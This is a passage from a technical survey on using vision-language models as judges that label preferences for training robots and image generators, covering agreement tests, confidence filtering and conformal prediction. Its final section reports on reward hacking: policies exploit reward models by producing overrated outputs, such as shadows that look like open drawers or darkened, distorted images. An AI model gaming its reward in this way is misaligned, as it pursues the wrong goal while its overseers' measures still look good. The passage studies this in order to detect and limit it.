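Suppose there are 100 pairs. Ana matches the others better on 18, the judge does so on 12, and they do equally well on 70. Ties count for both, so $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ is 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.006, and the judge counts as beating Ana despite doing worse. With a tolerance of 0.15, the p-value is 0.052, and it doesn't. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, the p-value at 0.15 would fall to about 0.01, so a failure may only mean that the check set was too small.

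The tolerance is how much worse than a person the judge may do in return for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when the tolerance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values make sense on cost grounds, since experts are expensive and hard to match, but a wrong label does the same damage in training however expensive a correct one would have been. A developer should choose the tolerance before seeing the results and report whether a stricter one would have changed the outcome.

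Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Only one dataset contained preferences between two candidates, which were text conversations. On that dataset, no model given a plain prompt beat any of the three experts, even though GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the pairs and the experts agreed with each other on 66%. The dataset has only 120 pairs with about two labels each, so the test had little statistical power.

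The results on photographs of skin lesions show why each criterion needs its own test, since a single verdict on lesion images would have hidden a difference between colour and shape. All the models that could process images passed on features of colour, such as the number of colours in a lesion, but had difficulty with shape, such as whether the border was irregular.

### What a pass leaves open

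A judge passes more easily when the annotators are careless or unqualified, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other. They also recommend a lower tolerance when agreement is poor.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for data in which different people label different items, as is common with preferences. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement within the original and altered panels. The judge passes if the replacement reliably raises disagreement by less than 10%. Their simulations give a clearer idea of when human agreement is too low for the test. A judge that labelled at random never passed when human agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05. They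 advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

Human agreement on image preferences can fall short of that. It was only 0.12 on both sets of image pairs tested, and 0.04 on preferences between generated videos. If the two options were about equally common, an agreement of 0.12 means that two people chose the same image on roughly 56% of pairs. A judge that passes on data like this replaces nearly random human labels with labels that are also nearly random. Before testing a judge on such data, the developer should find out whether clearer criteria or better annotators would increase agreement. Choices between two options also need a larger check set. In simulations with 200 items, 82% of the judges that were better than people passed the test when there were two possible labels, and at least 98% passed when there were four or more.

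Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 35.3% of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised the share to 47.3%, but some of that gain is probably luck, because the same items were used to choose the prompt and to decide whether the judge passed.

On one dataset of everyday photographs with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. However, people were right 94% of the time on these images. The result is less reassuring for specialised images, where people and judges may share more errors, because neither version of the test can detect shared errors.

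A judge can also pass overall but fail on a subgroup. Four models passed on a set of conversations labelled for safety, but three of them narrowly failed with at least one group when the researchers tested the annotators' 13 demographic groups separately. The same can happen with kinds of image, so a developer should test familiar and unfamiliar pairs separately.

### One verdict for each model, prompt and form of input

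MIST, the idiom experiment described earlier, applied Calderon and colleagues' test to 13 VLMs. Two groups of three people each labelled 100 sentences. One group knew the purpose of the study and the other had only the guidelines. No judge passed against the first group with any of the four prompts. Against the second, two judges passed at the recommended tolerance of 0.15, and seven passed with at least one prompt when the tolerance was raised to 0.2. The groups labelled different sentences, so the difference in results may come partly from the sentences.

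The judges' labels were also less stable than such a verdict suggests. Adding a matching or misleading picture changed about a fifth of them but hardly affected overall agreement with people. Only 37% of the labels that differed between the two pictures moved towards what the misleading one showed, although Omar and colleagues had expected misleading pictures to have that effect. The presence of a picture therefore seems to have mattered more than its content. The seven judges that passed in at least one setting changed fewer labels than the other six, 15.9% compared with 25.8% when the picture matched the sentence.

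MIST tested each judge only on the form of input that the people had seen, so it doesn't show that adding a picture turns a pass into a failure. Nobody labelled the same sentence twice, so we don't know how many labels people would have changed. The judges also ran without their reasoning modes, on a task about idioms. But if a fifth of the labels can change while agreement stays the same, checking one setup doesn't show that the individual labels from another are correct.

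The result of the check therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and form of input that the developer tested. If the developer checks a judge on single frames and then sends it three-frame clips, the result no longer applies. The same is true after a change to the model version, the image size or the wording of a criterion. If the change doesn't affect which candidate is better, the human labels remain valid and the developer only has to run the judge again.

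Reusing a check set to choose between prompts, however, inflates the winner's score. If a developer tries ten prompts that each judge 80% of pairs correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 84% on a check set of 200 pairs by luck alone. The developer should therefore choose the prompt on one set of labelled pairs and measure its final accuracy on a separate set.

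## Choosing which labels to accept and which to send to people

A check set shows how often a judge's labels are correct, but not which labels outside the set are wrong. If most of the errors are on pairs where the judge has low confidence, a developer can keep the high-confidence labels and pay people to label the rest.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs with 80% accuracy, and a confidence filter keeps 700 of them, on which the judge is right 88% of the time. Those 700 contain 616 of the 800 right labels, so the judge is right on only 184 of the other 300, or 61%. If people label those 300 instead and get 90% right, overall accuracy rises to about 89%. Sending people 300 random pairs would raise it to only 83%, so the filter adds nearly six points. The gain shrinks if the filtered-out pairs are hard for people too. If people get only 75% of them right, overall accuracy is 84%.

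### Sources of a confidence signal

The simplest signal is the confidence level the judge outputs when prompted for one. This method works with any model, which is one reason *ConfProBench* (2025) uses it to test multimodal judges. If the provider reveals token probabilities, a developer can instead use the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs where it reports 80% confidence. Filtering labels also requires confidence to be higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. A judge that is right on 75% of pairs and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which labels to keep.

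*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found nearly this pattern in a small text judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of chatbot conversations. The judge's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probability, differing from its accuracy by about 15 points on average, compared with 24. But stated confidence was useless as a filter, because a right label had a higher value than a wrong one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 65.8% for token probability. In multimodal models, the two signals can also contradict each other. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes models that state high confidence in an answer with a low token probability, and proposes combining both signals with a measure of how well they agree.

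Showing the judge a pair in both orders gives another signal, and its probabilities contain more information than its choices alone. Suppose a judge gives candidate A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.90 when it comes second, and on another pair gives 0.55 and 0.52. It chooses A in both orders each time, so counting votes treats the pairs alike, but the average probabilities are 0.925 and 0.535. Badshah and colleagues rank pairs by how far this average is from 0.5, which separated right labels from wrong ones better than counting votes did for every judge and dataset they compared. Their judges were text models from 2024, so the size of the advantage may differ for current VLMs.

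Repeating a query is less informative when the model nearly always gives the same answer. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, ten people and five VLMs chose between charts in 24 pairs, and each VLM judged every pair repeatedly with random sampling. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat, were more unanimous than the people on 21 to 24 of the pairs, compared with about 11 for a well-calibrated predictor. The typical gap in agreement was about the difference between a 7–3 split and a unanimous vote.

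The fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, varied its answers about as much as people did. But 57% of its responses named the wrong type of chart or none, so its answers probably varied because it misread the images rather than because the choices were close. A developer should therefore check whether disagreement between repeated answers predicts errors before using that disagreement to filter labels.

Abstention is a signal with only two levels, since the judge either chooses or declines to. How often it declines depends partly on the prompt, which can encourage caution. When Wu and colleagues tested five open models on pairs of frames from robot demonstrations, the models abstained on 75.9% of pairs at most five steps apart, but nearly 40% of the labels they gave were wrong. They still abstained on 67.4% of pairs 11 to 20 steps apart, where nearly all their labels were right. Abstention therefore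 left many wrong labels on the close pairs and may have discarded many usable comparisons on the clearer ones.

Confidence can also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the average gap between text models' confidence and accuracy was 17.6 points on familiar questions and 30.5 on out-of-distribution ones, with confidence averaged over several matching answers. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2, which still left the gap on unfamiliar questions larger than the original gap on familiar ones. Averaging over several prompts can also improve calibration.

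### Setting the threshold

Once a developer has a confidence signal, they choose a threshold above which to accept labels. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) calls this selective evaluation. A higher threshold makes the accepted labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The rejected pairs can go to a stronger judge first, so that people label only the pairs on which every judge has low confidence.

A developer could pick the lowest threshold that meets an error limit on the check set. But the threshold may have passed there by luck and let through more errors on new pairs. SCOPE adds a small safety margin. If $n$ is the number of accepted pairs in the check set, $e$ is the number of those that the judge got wrong, and $\alpha$ is the error limit, the threshold must satisfy

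$$e \le \alpha n - 1$$

With a limit of 10%, a threshold that accepts 120 pairs can have at most 11 errors instead of 12. A threshold that accepts fewer than ten pairs fails even with no errors. If several thresholds pass, the method uses the one that accepts the most pairs, and if none does, it rejects every label.

Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 pairs from each of three sets of human preferences about text. They used half the pairs to set the threshold and half to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With the error limit set at 10%, the average error among accepted labels was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many labels as simpler filters.

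The error limit holds only on average over possible check sets. Because the average error was close to 10%, many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. *Trust or Escalate* instead lets the developer limit the chance of choosing a threshold that allows too many errors, but this stricter guarantee usually means rejecting more labels. Badshah and colleagues also excluded ties, which are common with robot frames.

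### Conformal prediction

SCOPE's safety margin comes from a family of methods called conformal prediction. These turn a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They don't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but an inaccurate model produces ranges too wide to be useful.

In its basic form, for a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, it works like this:

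1. Collect a calibration sample, say 99 answers that people have also scored.
2. For each answer, calculate an error score, such as the distance between the predicted score and the human one.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 1.5.
4. For a new answer with a predicted score of 3.2, report the interval from 1.7 to 4.7.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, in which case the interval contains the human score. In general, for $n$ calibration examples and an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, the method uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up.

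*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to three VLM judges: LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored 5,717 answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge, covering 14 categories of visual task, each with one person's score from 1 to 5. The judges matched that score exactly only 32% to 34% of the time. A small neural network learned to predict the human score from the probabilities that a judge gave to the five possible scores. Conformal prediction then turned the network's output into intervals that should contain the human score 90% of the time.

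The intervals did contain it about 90% of the time, but they were wide. On the 1-to-5 scale, where an interval can be at most 4 points wide, the average widths were 2.85 for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. Once adjusted to whole scores, 68.8% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered the entire scale, so they ruled out no score.

The table gives LLaVA-Critic's results for some of the tasks.

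| Task | Interval width | Correlation with human scores | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 0.40 | 88% |
| Encyclopedia images (WIT) | 2.38 | 0.16 | 79% |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 0.51 | 73% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 3.37 | 0.38 | 65% |
| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 3.41 | 0.09 | 57% |
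| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 0.41 | 69% |

Kumar and colleagues summarise these interval widths as about 40% of the scale for aesthetics and natural images and about 70% for charts and mathematics. But they divide the width by 5, the number of possible scores, instead of by 4, the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Dividing by 4 gives widths from 52% of the scale for aesthetics to 88% for infographics. They also group AI-generated images with aesthetics, although AI-generated images had the second-widest intervals.

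The order of the tasks was similar for all three judges, so the intervals help identify material that is hard to score. Gemini's intervals were the narrowest overall, even though it gave its chosen score a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases. These probabilities were badly calibrated, but small differences among them still contained information about the human score.

### Good ranking and poor scoring

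Charts had the highest correlation of the 14 tasks but wide intervals, while encyclopedia images had narrower intervals but a low correlation. A judge can therefore tell better answers from worse ones even when its scores for them are wrong. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing pairs when intervals are wide, which fits the earlier evidence that judges are better at comparing answers than scoring them.

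However, "can rank" somewhat overstates the result. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.51 means that the judge and the person put about 67% of random pairs in the same order. The correlations also compare scores across answers to different questions about different images. The study didn't ask the judges to compare two answers to the same question, so it doesn't show how accurate their preference labels would be.

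Narrow intervals don't prove that the judge is good either. If people give most answers in a category similar scores, a method can predict a narrow range without using much information from the judge. This may be why encyclopedia images had narrow intervals despite a correlation of only 0.16.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over several people. Its intervals had an average width of 0.68, 4.5 times narrower than on the 14 tasks, and its correlation with people was 0.91. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to clearer labels and a better-defined task, but both changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal, because better labels help only if the judge's output is related to them. On a sample of the same captions, Phi-4's intervals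 had an average width of 3.60 and its correlation with people was only 0.13.

The 90% rate is also an average, and the rate can vary widely between good and bad answers. Before the adjustment to whole scores, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human score for 99.7% of the answers that people had scored 3, but for only 53.0% of those they had scored 1. All three judges scored bad answers too highly. Similarly, a limit on errors in preference labels can hold overall while the judge is wrong on half of the pairs of one kind.

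Calibrating each kind of material separately reduces this problem. When Kumar and colleagues divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups, intervals for the easy group became 16.6% narrower, and coverage for the hard group rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. A developer could likewise set separate thresholds for ordinary and infrared frames if there were enough labelled pairs of each.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new domain

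Conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of any result. In the example with 99 answers, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If a developer calibrates on everyday photographs and then uses the judge on angiograms, the new errors are likely to be larger. The interval would then contain the right score less than 90% of the time, and the developer couldn't tell from the calibration sample how much less.

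The same applies to a threshold for preference labels. Suppose that labels with confidence above 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time on ordinary drawer frames and 25% of the time on infrared frames. If the judge is equally confident on both, the filter accepts the same share of labels from each, despite the higher error rate on infrared frames.

Tests on text models confirm that coverage can fall. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calibrated judges on one collection of summaries and tested them on another, then swapped the two. Most settings missed the 90% coverage target, even though people had rated both collections on the same qualities.

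Changing only the text around a question can lower coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other models' answers. When those answers were all wrong, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. For low-confidence questions it fell from 87% to 47%, while the average a developer would monitor was still 76%.

Training a robot can break exchangeability even when the task stays the same. The policy produces different frames as it learns, so a threshold calibrated on its early, clumsy attempts may not suit later ones in which the drawer is nearly open. A developer therefore needs new human labels throughout training. Some should be for randomly chosen pairs that the filter has accepted, because labelling only the rejected pairs provides no check on the labels that go straight into training.

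*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts a calibration sample to a new domain by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new material, as measured by their embeddings. The method needs examples from the new domain but no labels for them. It improved coverage on multiple-choice questions, but it is unlikely to help with angiograms if nothing in the calibration sample resembles them. Like other methods based on embeddings, it also can't detect a new standard of quality.

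*CS-WCP* (2026) addresses a narrower problem where the kinds of material stay the same but their proportions change by an unknown amount. It produces sets of possible verdicts and recommends treating a large set as an abstention. For a new domain, the dependable remedy is still to label a sample from that domain and calibrate on it.

### Keeping enough labels while limiting serious errors

A filter can meet almost any error limit by rejecting nearly everything, so a useful requirement must also set a minimum share of labels to keep. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) examines the claim that at least one filter from a fixed list meets both conditions. Refuting it requires showing that every filter on the list fails.

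They found that exposing a false claim about a filter's error rate takes many more labelled cases when the filter is flexible. In one simulation, the filter had to limit errors to 10%, but the true error rate was 14% whatever it accepted. If the filter had to keep at least half the cases and could accept only one continuous range of confidence scores, an auditor needed about 2,000 labelled cases to expose the failure 80% of the time. If it could combine up to four ranges, the auditor needed about 4,400. When the filter had to keep 90% of the cases, these numbers fell to about 750 and 1,300, because the filter had less freedom in what to reject.

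Cieślak and Czyżewski then used Kumar and colleagues' data to test six filters on the three VLM judges. The filters used the probability of the most likely score, the spread of the probabilities or the gap between the top two, each with a looser and a stricter threshold. Each filter had to keep at least 60% of the judgments. Cieślak and Czyżewski counted a score more than one point from the human's as a serious error. Without a filter, the judges made serious errors on 24% to 30% of answers.

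For each judge, they divided the data ten times into a calibration part and two test parts. All 60 test parts had a range of error limits at which all six filters failed, but a sample could fail to show this. Within that range, the observed data are equivalent to a mixture of hypothetical datasets, in each of which at least one filter would pass, so it is harder to rule out all six together. The typical range was 5 to 6 percentage points wide. When they chose a limit using one test part, the result also held on the other in 28 of 30 cases.

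On the Polaris captions, the range shrank to about a third of a point, and the result carried over in only three of ten cases. Uncertainty about filters is therefore a much smaller problem when the judge is accurate and the labels are clean. The study covers scores rather than preference pairs and excludes changes of domain. It gives developers a reason to choose a filter on one set of labels and test it on another, as they would with a prompt.

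### Avoiding pairs the judge can't decide

These filters work after the judge has answered, so every rejected label has already used a query. SPEAR avoids many such queries by favouring pairs that the judge is likely to label. It predicts which pairs these are using features from a VLM's image encoder, including overall differences between the frames and differences between small regions. The predictor learns from the judge's earlier responses and keeps updating as the robot's behaviour changes.

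The method multiplies this predicted chance of an answer by an estimate of how much the answer would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. For example, the judge can easily compare a shut drawer with a fully open one, but the reward model may already rank them correctly. The reward model may be very uncertain about two frames of nearly shut drawers, but the judge is likely to abstain. SPEAR then picks a varied batch from the pairs with high combined values to avoid near-duplicates.

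On the drawer task, this nearly halved the share of queries that ended in abstention. A version without SPEAR's other additions needed 676 usable labels to reach 30% success, only slightly fewer than random selection, so most of the saving came from sending fewer queries that ended in abstention.

The full method reached an average success rate of 88.9% on six simulated tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F with the same judge. But SPEAR also starts training with a reward program written by a VLM and adds periods of random exploration, so better pairs explain only part of the gap. Wu and colleagues tested the choice of pairs separately on the drawer task:

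| How the pairs were chosen | Final success |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.0% |
| By the reward model's uncertainty | 21.0% |
| By the chance of an answer | 69.7% |
| By both | 80.7% |

The variation between runs was large, at 13 to 24 points, so it is uncertain whether using both is better than using the chance of an answer alone. This test also used a simulated judge, programmed to abstain less and make fewer errors as the true difference in progress grew. Choosing pairs that the judge was likely to answer therefore also favored pairs that it was likely to answer correctly.

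SPEAR's predictor learns only whether the judge will answer, and a real judge can answer confidently but wrongly on unfamiliar images. If it mistakes shadows for open drawers, for example, the method may favour exactly those pairs. Developers should check the judge's labels on the selected pairs against human labels, because a low abstention rate doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

### Cheap labels with an expensive backup

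In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use an expensive oracle, which can be a person or a large VLM, only for the harder comparisons. Their method, ROVED, gets most labels from an embedding model that measures how closely each frame matches the written instruction. ROVED adds up these values for each of two 50-step clips and prefers the clip with the higher total.

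To find doubtful labels, ROVED compares each one with the reward model's own prediction:

- If the two agree well enough, it keeps the label. The threshold for this changes during training.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%, it reverses the label.
- If the disagreement is between these limits, it treats the label as uncertain and may send the pair to the oracle.

Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 new pairs and sends up to 32 uncertain ones to the oracle. The oracle's answers train the reward model and adjust small layers added to the embedding model, so the embedding model's labels should improve over time. The added layers also learn to predict which action led from one frame to the next, which helps the embedding model adapt as the robot's behaviour changes.

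Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE, a method that gets all its labels from the oracle, on eight simulated tasks. On most tasks, ROVED did about as well with half as many oracle labels. It needed about two thirds fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When it started the drawer task with an embedding model already adapted to opening a door, it needed 90% fewer, or 2,500 oracle labels instead of 25,000.

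With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F on a few tasks while using 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. It also saves a lot of time, because an embedding label took less than 0.009 seconds and a Gemini label took about 5 seconds.

Sending the uncertain pairs to the oracle accounted for only part of the benefit. When the researchers sent random pairs instead, results were worse than with the full method but could still be better than PEBBLE's with the same number of oracle labels. This suggests that the model-generated labels helped even without careful selection. Rewards taken directly from the embedding models failed to produce meaningful success, so those labels weren't enough on their own.

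ROVED can miss errors on unfamiliar material because its reward model learns largely from the embedding model's labels, so both can come to share a mistake. If both treat a shadow as an open drawer, they agree, and the pair never reaches the oracle. ROVED also reverses labels when the two models strongly disagree. This is risky for the same reason, since it assumes that the reward model is right. Having people label a small random sample of pairs, including some that ROVED would have accepted or reversed, would catch mistakes that its measure of uncertainty can't.

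## What wrong labels do to the reward model and the policy

Filters and human checks reduce the number of wrong labels, but some will remain. RL-VLM-F produced working policies from labels that were often wrong, so a reward model can tolerate some errors. How many it can tolerate depends on which pairs are mislabeled. A judge that mislabels a random fifth of all pairs does much less damage than one that mislabels every pair of a particular kind.

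### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge reverses the right label on a share $e$ of pairs, whatever they show. If an error-free judge would prefer frame B with probability $P$, this judge prefers it with probability

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With $P$ = 0.88 and $e$ = 0.2, the result is 0.73. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened:

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

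Wrong labels move the preference closer to an even split, but B stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. More labels can make up for the weaker signal. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to tell which frame is ahead grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

More labels don't restore the original differences between rewards. When $e$ is 0.2, wrong labels lower a probability of 0.88 to 0.73, which reduces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula from 2.0 to 1.0. $P'$ can't exceed 0.8 at that error rate, however much better B is, so the reward model can't learn a difference above 1.4 from direct comparisons. A policy that has to weigh a large gain against a small risk may therefore choose wrongly even if the reward model ranks every pair of frames correctly.

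Position bias can act like random error when the program randomises the order of the frames. If a judge picks the second frame regardless of content on 40% of pairs and is right on the rest, it is wrong on half of that 40%, or 20% of all pairs. These errors favour neither frame, so the effect is the same as $e$ = 0.2.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random errors in the reward affect language models learning to write short Python programs. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and for some groups of attempts they reversed every test result. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, though the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score was two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

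They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. Each score comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in how often they erred and in the kinds of errors they made. The artificial errors were new each time a problem came up, while a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

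### Errors tied to the content can reverse the preference

Suppose a judge is right on 85% of pairs of ordinary scenes but only 35% of pairs in which the robot's arm hides the edge of the drawer. If the edge is hidden in one pair in ten, the judge is right on 80% overall, as in the random example. But on the pairs with a hidden edge, $e$ is 0.65 and a true preference of 0.88 becomes 0.39, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong frame.

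More labels only strengthen that preference. The chance that most labels on such scenes are right falls from 24% with five labels to 6% with 25. The reward model may still get these scenes right if it generalises from ordinary ones, but a flexible model with enough examples will learn the wrong preference for them.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a similar condition for rewards that mark answers only as right or wrong. The policy improves if the grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and gets worse if it approves wrong ones more often. A grader can meet this condition on average but fail it on one kind of problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found such uneven errors in the tests used to grade programs. The faulty tests did little harm to average performance, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks.

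### Labels of fixed accuracy

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, where the robot also gets a true reward for completing the task, the judge's labels only train a potential $\Phi$, an estimate of how promising each state is. Moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the robot discounts each later step. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, these additions cancel except at the ends:

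$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The method sets the final potential to zero, so shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return whatever the robot does. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

To measure how much label accuracy matters, the experiment replaced the judge with a program that labeled from the true positions, then reversed a chosen share of the labels. The task was opening a door, with 20 runs at each level of accuracy. Learning was faster with more accurate labels, and 60% accuracy was enough for a clear gain. Below 50%, the robot at first did worse than with the true reward alone but later did better, even when every label was wrong.

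This is plausible because the true reward alone is a weak baseline, giving the robot no signal until it happens to open the door, which may never occur in many runs. Even a misleading potential can change how the robot explores, and once the door opens, the true reward guides learning. RL-VLM-F has no true reward, so labels that were always wrong would teach the robot to keep the door shut.

The same study also added the output of an RL-VLM-F reward model directly to the true reward, without the cancelling formula. This helped with learning to open a window and a microwave, where 54.7% and 75.3% of the judge's labels, respectively, were right in a separate test. It interfered with learning to turn on a stove burner, although 70.2% of the labels for that task were right. The tasks differ in difficulty and the window task used a different judge, but overall accuracy didn't predict which labels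 would help.

A reward model's accuracy is a better guide to the policy's success when the models being compared make similar kinds of error. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with successive versions of one reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between its accuracy and the robots' success. On a real robot, training with RoboReward 8B raised the success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%. Training with the less accurate Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised it to only 10%, while training with a person's verdicts raised it to 75%.

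### Similar scenes and hidden objects

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random label errors with errors that depend on the content of the pairs. A program labelled pairs of movements by three simulated walking and running robots, then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. Some reversals were random, while others targeted pairs of similar movements, pairs with very different joint forces, or pairs that the reward model rated as close.

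They mainly tested RIME, a method for training on unreliable labels. Like ROVED, it keeps labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly disagree. This works for random errors, which stand out from the pattern in most labels, but the reward model can learn errors that follow a pattern.

On the running task with 30% of labels reversed, RIME's average final score was 473 when the reversals were random and 182 when they targeted pairs that the reward model found close. But on the walking task with 40% reversed, the score was higher when the errors targeted similar movements (360) than when they were random (120). Scores varied widely among the five runs.

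Compared with three methods that lack its filter, RIME came first in 6% of comparisons on the running task, 37% on the walking task and 44% on the task with a four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so only the running result suggests that filtering was a disadvantage. SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst, perhaps because it spread the original errors to more pairs.

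Li and colleagues then used real VLM judges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mislabelled 45.8% of pairs on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Training on its labels still gave a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 for training on labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of the VLM's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm.

The judges were less useful when the task was to push a football into a goal. The error rate was 46.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 29.6% for the 72-billion-parameter one, and the robot did not learn the task from any judge's labels. Many errors were again on similar images. In other cases the goal almost hid the ball, and the judge may have missed it. The larger models had only one run each.

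A developer should measure both how often the judge chooses the wrong frame and how much worse that frame is. For the drawer task, a judge that is wrong by one centimetre on 20% of pairs is probably safer than one that is wrong by twenty centimetres on 5% of pairs. The exception is a task that depends on the last centimetre, such as closing a latch.

### Training seeks out overrated outputs

A check set measures errors on existing outputs, but training changes the outputs. Suppose the reward model overrates one frame in 1,000 because the gripper's shadow looks like an open drawer. This mistake barely affects accuracy on the check set. But if the robot gets more reward for casting the shadow than for opening the drawer, training will make such frames common. The policy will then produce outputs on which nobody has tested the judge or the reward model.

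An undeserved reward is more dangerous than a missed success because it gives the policy the wrong goal rather than delaying its learning. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found this with older models that reward similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour. Agents trained this way often did worse than agents that received only a bonus for exploring.

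Newer VLMs can still be exploited in this way. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often approved attempts too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. On a can-moving task, it approved 26.1% of the clips that showed the task unfinished.

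Image generators exploit reward models too. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), scores from UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to rate pictures, rose steadily while the pictures became unnaturally dark. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on several rewards. Training on a reward usually raised the measures closest to it and lowered others. Under every reward, the generator produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

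The rewards did little to discourage these distortions. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one picture was sound and the other had a visible fault. UnifiedReward scored the sound picture higher in 86 pairs and the faulty one higher in 24, with ties in the other 92. HPS, an older reward model based on CLIP, scored the sound picture higher in 108. Training on HPS did, however, raise the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45.

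Correct labels can also teach a reward model to overrate outputs. HPSv3's developers trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than a million preference pairs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models. Training raised accuracy at predicting people's choices from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered accuracy at matching images to descriptions, including counts and positions, from 89.4% to 76.5%.

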